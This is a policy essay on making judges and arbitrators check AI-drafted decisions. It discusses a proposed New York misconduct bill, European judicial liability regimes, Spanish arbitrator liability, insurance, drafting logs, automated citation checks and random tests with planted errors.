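On November 16, 2026, Michelle Hinchey, a Democratic state senator, introduced a bill that would make it misconduct for New York's judges to knowingly or recklessly include, rely on or adopt fabricated legal authority in a judicial writing. The bill would not ban AI or make using it misconduct in itself, so the headline of the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) is misleading.

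Under the New York bill, the fabricated authority must be material, meaning that it could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. The definition covers seriously false descriptions of real sources as well as invented sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026). The bill excludes good-faith interpretations of the law, immaterial typing errors and other minor mistakes that the judge can quickly correct.

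Under the bill, the State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which already disciplines New York's judges, would investigate. It would have to consider how many fabrications there were, how much they mattered, whether they affected the result, and what training or checking procedures the judge had. It could choose a sanction case by case or refer its finding to the state Assembly for possible impeachment. The commission told the Queens Daily Eagle that it was still reviewing the proposal (*New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026). Hinchey plans to press for a vote in the 2027 session and says the law would be the first of its kind in the country.

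The bill's main strength is that a commission could act on an invented precedent without deciding whether the ruling was right. The word "adopting" should also cover an invented precedent that a lawyer put into a proposed order, so a judge could not avoid responsibility by blaming the lawyer.

But the bill leaves out a great deal:

- **Invented facts.** It covers legal authority. The four declarations that were not in the record in Mississippi would apparently fall outside it, although the phrases wrongly attributed to the statute might be covered.
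- **Ordinary carelessness.** Recklessness normally means ignoring a risk one knows about. A judge who had no idea that an intern was using ChatGPT could say that there was no known risk to ignore.
- **Unread drafts with real citations.** A judge could sign these every day without breaching the rule.
- **The injured party.** A finding of misconduct would not reverse the ruling or pay anyone.
- **Everyone else who signs.** The bill does not reach arbitrators or federal judges in New York.

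New York's courts already require staff to take a training course before they use AI, and allow only approved tools. This could strengthen the bill, because a judge who has taken a course on fake citations would struggle to deny knowing about the risk. The bill also covers only fabricated authorities, which makes it easy to enforce and leaves little room for complaints about honest rulings. It would probably be effective against the errors that litigants find most easily, but would do nothing about other errors.

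### When the state pays

Some European countries compensate people for judicial errors but don't let them sue the judge. In *Köbler v Austria* (2003), the European Court of Justice required states to provide compensation for certain breaches of EU law by their courts. Köbler, a professor in Innsbruck, wanted a pay supplement that required 15 years of service at Austrian universities, and argued that EU law required Austria to count his years in Germany too. Austria's highest administrative court ruled against him. He could not appeal, so he sued the state for the loss the judgment had caused.

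Austria objected that such claims would threaten judges' independence. The Court of Justice answered that the state would be paying, not the judge, and that people need protection from courts of last instance because nobody can appeal their decisions. It held that a state is liable if the EU rule gave rights to individuals, the court manifestly breached it, and the breach directly caused the loss. Köbler lost because the Austrian court's misreading of EU law was not a manifest breach. Few claimants have succeeded since. Such claims are also unavailable to a party whose case involves only national law, or who lost in a lower court and could have appealed.

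German law is much less generous. The state ordinarily pays for officials' wrongful acts, but under section 839 of the Civil Code there is no liability for a wrong judgment unless the judge's breach of duty was a crime, such as taking a bribe or deliberately perverting the law. German lawyers call this the judges' privilege, though its main purpose is to stop the loser from reopening a final case. A judge who carelessly signed a faulty draft would not have committed a crime, so neither the judge nor the state would pay.

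A judge who knowingly skips a required step can be criminally liable. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction of a judge who had authorised restraints on people in care homes without holding the hearings that the law required, and had written false records of them. A judge who only relied too heavily on a machine's draft would be far from this conduct, though one who recorded a review that never took place would be closer to it.

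Italy has gone furthest towards making judges contribute to compensation. Italians voted in a 1987 referendum to repeal the old limits on judges' liability, after a court had wrongly convicted the television presenter Enzo Tortora of working with the Naples mafia. In 1988 parliament passed a law that lets injured parties sue the state for malice, gross fault or denial of justice. The state could then recover up to a third of a year's salary from the judge. But the law excluded the interpretation of legal rules and the assessment of evidence, which are most of what judges do, and a court had to approve each claim before it could proceed. People filed about 400 claims in roughly 25 years, of which only seven reportedly succeeded.

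The Court of Justice held in 2006 and 2011 that these exclusions were incompatible with *Köbler*. In 2015 Italy abolished the preliminary approval, extended gross fault to manifest breaches of the law, and raised the limit on what a judge must repay to half a year's net salary, with no limit for malice. The government must now seek repayment from the judge when the error resulted from malice or inexcusable negligence.

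| System | When the state pays for a wrong judgment | What the judge may have to repay |
|---|---|---|
| EU law (*Köbler*) | Manifest breach of EU law by a court of last instance | Left to national law |
| Germany | The judge's breach of duty was a crime | The state may claim for intent or gross negligence |
| Italy, since 2015 | Malice, gross fault or denial of justice | Up to half a year's net salary; no limit for malice |

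Gross fault in Italy includes asserting a fact that the case file indisputably rules out, or denying one that it indisputably establishes. This definition fits machine errors well. An Italian judge who relied on declarations that were not in the file would run a serious risk of being found grossly at fault. The claimant would need only the judgment and the file, not the judge's drafts or evidence of what the judge was thinking. Overlooking a letter would be harder to classify as gross fault, unless the letter settled the point beyond dispute.

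Even so, the financial risk to an individual judge is small. From a judge who takes home €60,000 a year, the state can recover at most €30,000 for negligence. If 2% of claims succeeded, as under the old law, and the state recovered the maximum every time, each claim would cost the judge €600 on average. The average cost per error would be much lower, because a party must normally use up the available appeals before claiming, and most errors never lead to a claim. The 2015 law may have raised the success rate, but the rate would have to rise a great deal before the money mattered more to a judge than the time saved by not checking.

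Italian judges nonetheless protested that the new law would make them timid, and several courts asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of it. In 2017 the court upheld the removal of the preliminary approval, reasoning that judges are protected as long as the claim is against the state and the state can recover money from the judge only on narrow grounds. There seems to be no good evidence on whether Italian judges have since become more careful or more defensive.

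## Which reforms would give protected reviewers a reason to check?

Judges and arbitrators already have plenty of guidance to check machine drafts, but hardly any of it carries a penalty. Random tests with planted errors look like the most promising proposal for giving them a stronger reason, because the tests could expose, without a lawsuit, someone who signs fluent drafts unread. No court or arbitral institution appears to have tried them. Personal liability would probably achieve less than its supporters hope, since an insurer or the government would usually pay.

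### What the rules require now

The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 recommends that judges verify AI output. It also reminds them that they are accountable for all work done with AI, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to Grassley. The letter mentioned no penalty for ignoring the guidance. The judiciary has never published the guidance, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The task force behind the guidance has made 30 recommendations and may add more within a year.

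A losing party cannot easily rely on guidance that outsiders cannot read. In Australia, the Human Rights Law Centre argued that guidelines for judges should be public, one of several views collected in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*.

New York's policy, which appears in the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), is public and mandatory. It requires anyone who uses generative AI for court work to review the output thoroughly, and judges bear "the ultimate responsibility" for their opinions. The state's rules of judicial conduct still apply, so a judge who signed drafts unread could in principle face discipline, but the disciplinary body would first have to find out. A tool's approval means only that it is technologically safe, and the first approved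 list included ChatGPT even though the policy describes general-purpose AI programs as unsuitable for legal research and writing.

The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines state that AI cannot replace judges' exclusive responsibility for decisions, according to Torys' *AI will not be judging you*. The guidelines are advisory, although the council also handles complaints about federally appointed judges. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline is also advisory and binds an arbitrator only if the parties or the tribunal adopt it.

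The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the checking itself. It treats AI systems that help courts or arbitrators research or apply the law as high-risk. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias, while the deployer, whoever uses the system professionally, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

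A breach can lead to a substantial fine for the provider or deployer. The deployer would normally be the court, not the judge. An arbitrator who chose and paid for a drafting tool might count as a deployer and risk a fine personally.

A breach of the duty would be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one bad decision rarely shows automation bias, and that only another legal procedure can establish whether a judgment is correct. They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. A warning would cost a provider little and give a judge no new reason to check.

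The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on them will need to confirm which date applies.

| Rules | What they ask of the reviewer | What happens to a reviewer who ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| US federal interim guidance | Verify AI output; consider disclosing AI use | No specific penalty; ordinary misconduct complaint |
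| New York court policy | Use approved tools, take training, review all output | Possible discipline under existing conduct rules |
| Canadian Judicial Council guidelines | Keep responsibility for decisions | No specific penalty; ordinary complaints process |
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators guideline | Avoid giving AI any task that could influence the decision | Usually nothing; a possible challenge to the award if the parties adopted it |
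| EU AI Act | Oversee the system competently | Fine for the provider or deployer, seldom for the individual |

### The case for changing nothing

Some lawyers think new rules are unnecessary because whoever signs a document is already fully responsible for it, though they have made this argument mostly about court filings. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, reports that more than sixty American judges have issued orders on lawyers' use of AI, and that critics consider these orders needless because lawyers already face sanctions for inaccurate filings. New York's committee decided against making lawyers disclose their use of AI, and one of its subcommittees thought education more promising than bans or disclosure rules.

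The argument applies to judges too. In England, Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, emphasised judges' "personal responsibility" for everything produced in their name when he welcomed the guidance announced in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). A judge who accepts that responsibility needs no separate rule for each new tool. Rules written for today's tools may soon become obsolete and may discourage judges from using accurate tools. Neals and Wingate tightened their procedures without a new law, and the publicity has probably made other judges more careful.

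This is a good argument against inventing new duties, because the duty to read a decision before signing it is already very clear. It is much less convincing as an argument about incentives. A lawyer's responsibility is backed by fines, such as those imposed on Irion and Egli, but a judge's is not. Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, points out in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that a judge's mistake can do more damage than a lawyer's, because the ruling becomes law and may affect later cases. Schlegel wants judges to take full responsibility for every word, but also calls for clear policies and training.

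Changing nothing would be reasonable if judges' consciences and reputations already made them check carefully. The Utah warrants suggest that this is true of only some judges.

### Making reviewers pay for gross fault

A legislature could keep immunity for ordinary mistakes but let injured parties sue a reviewer for gross fault, such as signing a text unread. This would change reviewers' own behaviour. It is easier to justify for arbitrators than for judges. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *To Insure or Not to Insure* (2019) describes a widely held view that arbitrators fall between judges and ordinary service providers, and so should be liable for gross negligence and intentional wrongs but not for simple carelessness.

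Spain makes arbitrators liable for damage caused by "bad faith, recklessness or willful misconduct", as translated in Mondaq (2017). This is narrower than its 1988 arbitration law, which made them liable even for negligence. Guerrero and Badenes (2018), two lawyers in Spain, call the change a significant reform.

In the best-known case, a tribunal of three arbitrators ordered the sportswear company Puma in 2010 to pay €98 million to a former distributor, Estudio 2000. Puma had appointed one of the three, Santiago Gastón, who disagreed about the amount. Wolters Kluwer's *Puma v. Estudio 2000* recounts that the other two met without telling him, changed the draft, finished it and sent it to the parties on the same day. A Madrid court annulled the award in 2011. In 2017 Spain's Supreme Court held the two arbitrators personally liable and ordered them to return their fees to Puma, which came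 to €1.5 million plus interest.

The sum was about 1.5% of the award, but losing a fee of that size would worry almost any arbitrator. A penalty can therefore encourage care without covering the victim's whole loss. However, the missing signature gave Puma a reason to investigate, and an arbitrator who signs a machine's draft unread leaves no such clue. Orders like the Spanish one are also extremely rare worldwide, according to GAR's *Spanish Supreme Court declares arbitrators liable for excluding colleague*.

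A rule that makes judges liable only for gross fault is less open to the objection that fear of lawsuits makes judges defensive and so less independent, because they can avoid liability by reading the file. A rich loser could still allege that an honest judge had not read the draft. A court could require some objective sign of gross fault, such as a witness in the decision who doesn't exist, before letting the case continue, but that would protect reviewers whose unread drafts contain no obvious mistakes.

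### What insurance does to the incentive

Since 2011 Spanish law has also required insurance for arbitrators' liability, so that victims can collect. The institution running the arbitration normally arranges it, and arbitrators who work without an institution need their own. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Liability Insurance in Arbitration*, insurers first tried to design a special policy for arbitrators. The Madrid Bar Association and the insurer MAPFRE then extended lawyers' existing policies to cover arbitration, without raising the premium.

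This suggests that insurance need not be expensive. It also suggests that the insurers expected hardly any claims, since somebody would have charged for covering a serious risk that arbitrators would have to pay damages. Liability that hardly ever leads to claims gives arbitrators little reason to be careful.

American judges have bought malpractice insurance too, despite their immunity. Immunity did not cover decisions such as firing staff, and in 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed people who won certain civil rights cases against judges to recover their legal fees. Congress largely reversed that ruling in 1996. Cohen (1990), in *Judicial Malpractice Insurance*, studied the policies that followed. The main insurer covered 2,496 state judges, most of whom paid $800 a year for up to $2 million of coverage with no deductible.

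Ohio paid roughly $2 million in premiums from 1985 to 1988 to insure all of its state judges, about 790 people. Over the same period the insurer paid out about $217,000, all of it for legal defence rather than damages, and reserved another $227,000 for pending claims. Together, the payments and reserves came to about $140 per judge per year, compared with a group premium of $650 in 1989. Cohen concluded that the insurance cost far more than the risk justified. These figures do not show what cover would cost if judges became liable for gross fault, because they are old and claims would rise under such a rule.

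If judges could be sued, they probably wouldn't pay the damages themselves. The man who compiled a national survey of lawsuits against judges knew of no case in which a judge had personally paid a judgment or settlement. "The state finds the money," he told Cohen. If the state or an insurer pays everything, liability compensates victims but barely changes what the reviewer personally stands to lose.

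A deductible would preserve some of the incentive, but only if claims succeeded fairly often. In the worked example, the reviewer's stake is $6,000 per error, and the tool that makes errors in 5% of drafts causes expected harm of $3,333 per decision. If reviewers had to pay the first $10,000 of any successful claim, and one error in five led to such a claim, their stake would rise to $8,000 and the expected harm would fall to $2,500. If only one error in a hundred did, their stake would rise by $100 and the harm would hardly change.

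Cohen thought judges who wanted this insurance should buy it themselves, because state-paid cover relieves them of liability they ought to bear. He also noted that a private insurer would teach judges to avoid any conduct that might provoke a lawsuit, while the state's own lawyers would more properly teach them to avoid breaking the law. Insurance could therefore encourage the defensive judging that immunity is meant to prevent. A Nevada state senator opposed paying for judges' cover, saying the committee had no duty "to ensure mediocrity in the judiciary".

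### Making the court or institution pay

Another approach leaves the individual immune and makes the court system or arbitral institution pay damages. Italy and the EU already do this for some judicial errors, and Spanish law lets an injured party sue an arbitral institution directly. The aim is to influence the people who choose the drafting tool, train its users and set each judge's caseload. A court administration might be able to give judges with thousands of open cases more time for checking, which they cannot create themselves.

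Taxpayers or the institution's customers would pay for the compensation. The amount of checking it encouraged would depend on how many victims collected. In the worked example, a court that compensated everyone in full would pay $100,000 per error, and it would want judges to spend the ideal 3.2 hours on the less accurate tool's drafts. If it paid for only 6% of errors, each error would cost it $6,000 on average. That equals the judge's own stake, so the court would have no financial reason to ask for more checking.

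There is little evidence that public bodies respond to such costs the way they do in the model. Michigan's legislature paid for the MiDAS settlement, so the state's unemployment agency did not have to. Making a court pay from its own budget would give it a stronger incentive to check, but would leave it less money for hearing cases.

Judges could reasonably object that a court administration facing large claims would start supervising how they decide cases. It might discourage rulings against litigants who often sue. One answer is to make the court liable only for errors that anyone can verify without reopening the merits, such as citing an invented case or a witness who never testified. The administration could then pay less in claims by requiring better procedures, and would gain nothing by influencing results.

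Arbitral institutions seem better suited to this kind of liability, particularly if they supply the drafting tool. They set their own fees, so they can spread the cost over all their customers, and parties who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. An institution could volunteer to refund its fees and the arbitrator's whenever a court annulled an award because nobody had reviewed the draft. Many institutions would need insurance first. Wolters Kluwer reports that a survey for the Swiss Arbitration Association asked 82 institutions about liability insurance, and only 22 replied. More than half of those had cover for themselves, but they rarely provided it to arbitrators.

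### Disclosure and logs

Disclosure would give losing parties a better chance of finding out how a decision was made. Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, argues that judges should be transparent about using AI because secrecy threatens public trust. But losing parties would learn almost nothing from a standard sentence saying that AI assisted with the decision. They would need to know whether AI did research, polished the judge's text or drafted the reasons before the judge had decided, and who checked the result.

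Every losing party might challenge a decision that mentioned AI, though no study seems to have counted how often this happens. If losing parties did this, judges who were honest about using AI would face the most challenges, and others would learn not to mention it. Requiring the drafting system to keep an automatic log would avoid that problem, because the record would not depend on the judge's candour.

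Storing a record of when the judge opened the draft and the case file would cost very little. The court could keep the record sealed and answer only a narrow question from the losing party, such as whether the judge opened the draft before signing. If a court issued 1,000 machine-drafted decisions a year, every losing party asked, and a clerk needed ten minutes to check each record, the requests would take about 170 hours a year, and most would go no further. Questioning the judge in every case would take far longer and be much more intrusive.

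Some judges would object that the log exposes their deliberations. The drafts and prompts in it might, so a court should release those only where there is strong evidence that nobody reviewed the decision. The opening times would not expose deliberations.

The log of a single case can mislead, but patterns over many cases would be harder to fake or explain away. If a judge approved hundreds of 20-page drafts, each within a minute of opening it, a chief judge would have good reason to question the judge. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the timestamps of oversight decisions for signs of inattention. The Utah study was possible only because the warrant system kept this kind of record.

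The AI Act will require deployers to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. An appeal can easily take longer, so courts should keep the logs until no further challenge is possible.

### Citation checks and required steps

Courts could have software look up every authority in an order before the clerk's office issues it, and block the order if it can't find a case or quotation. A judge could override the block with a short explanation, since the software may miss genuine decisions that are unpublished or foreign. This would be cheap and would barely affect independence, because the software checks only citations and quotations, not who should win.

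The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits already use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against procedural and technical rules, according to InternetUA. Checking a court's own orders would be a modest extension. Building the check into the docket system matters because Neals and Wingate both had citation tools in their chambers, but the faulty drafts were not run through them.

An automatic citation check would stop most *hallucinated authority* but would miss an ignored letter, an invented fact or a real case that does not support the argument. It could also make reviewers less careful about everything else. Suppose fake citations account for two of every five errors by the tool with a 5% error rate. Removing them would lower the rate to 3%, at which point the reviewer in the worked example stops checking, so expected harm would fall only from $3,333 to $3,000. The check would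 also remove the clue that most often shows losing parties that a draft went unread.

Citation checks are still worth having, but they work better alongside steps that make the reviewer engage with the case. Having judges write down the result and their main reasons before they can open the machine's draft would be more useful than Wingate's rule on printing cases. This might take half an hour or more, and it would restore some of the reading that writing a decision used to require. The judge could then compare the draft with their own view instead of starting from the machine's.

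Courts could also replace the single signature with a short series of questions about the key facts and legal requirements, each linked to the relevant page in the file, as in the Los Angeles experiment. That experiment did not test the questions separately, so nobody knows how much they helped.

Judges may feel that such requirements intrude on how they think, although procedural rules already make federal judges set out findings of fact after a trial without a jury, and few people consider that a threat to their independence. The more practical problem is that a tired judge can answer the questions by copying from the draft, as some participants in the experiment with image bonuses copied the AI system's answers.

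### Random tests with planted errors

In its October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the English Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promises "robust testing" of AI tools. Testing a tool shows how often its drafts are wrong, but not whether anyone reads them. To find that out, a court could occasionally send a reviewer a draft with a deliberate error and see whether the reviewer catches it.

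Airport security services already add images of fictitious weapons to the X-ray pictures that their staff examine. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The same may be true of errors in drafts. If so, planting errors could keep reviewers alert as tools improve and real errors become rarer. This is an inference from a simpler task, and only a trial with judges or arbitrators could confirm it.

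A test needs a consequence for failing, but the consequence need not involve money or a judge's job. A reviewer who missed a planted error could lose access to the drafting tool for the next three decisions. Writing each decision by hand takes ten hours in the worked example, so the penalty would take 30 hours of the reviewer's time, worth about $6,000. It would also take machine drafts away from reviewers who do not check them.

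The better tool in that example makes errors in 1% of drafts. Without tests, the reviewer never checks, and the expected harm is $1,000 per decision. If the court plants errors in 5% of drafts, an unread draft costs the reviewer an expected $357 instead of $60. Checking for about 35 minutes then becomes worthwhile, and the expected harm to real parties falls to about $560. For each decision, the tests take an extra $116 of the reviewer's time and save the parties about $440. The court would also have to pay someone to prepare the tests. These numbers assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

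The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter most, such as a missing letter or a misread contract, not just fake citations. The system must stop a test draft from becoming a real order, even if the reviewer signs it. Altered copies of closed cases would be safer than live cases, though a reviewer might recognise them.

Judges would have reason to distrust tests run by a government ministry, which could target a judge whose rulings it disliked. The judiciary should run the tests itself, select the drafts at random and publish only overall results. The tests should use errors that every competent lawyer would recognise, so that no judge fails for holding an unusual view of the law.

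Courts could supplement the planted-error tests by auditing real decisions. The Los Angeles audit took roughly 130 hours of students' time and found mistakes that no litigant had reported. An audit measures the harm that reached real parties, while planted errors show which reviewers are checking and give them a reason to continue.

The American Arbitration Association could start testing reviewers with planted errors sooner than most courts, because it supplies the drafts, trains the arbitrators who review them and could make the tests a condition of joining its panel. If it published the share of these errors that arbitrators caught, parties could judge what the human review adds before they agree to use the service.
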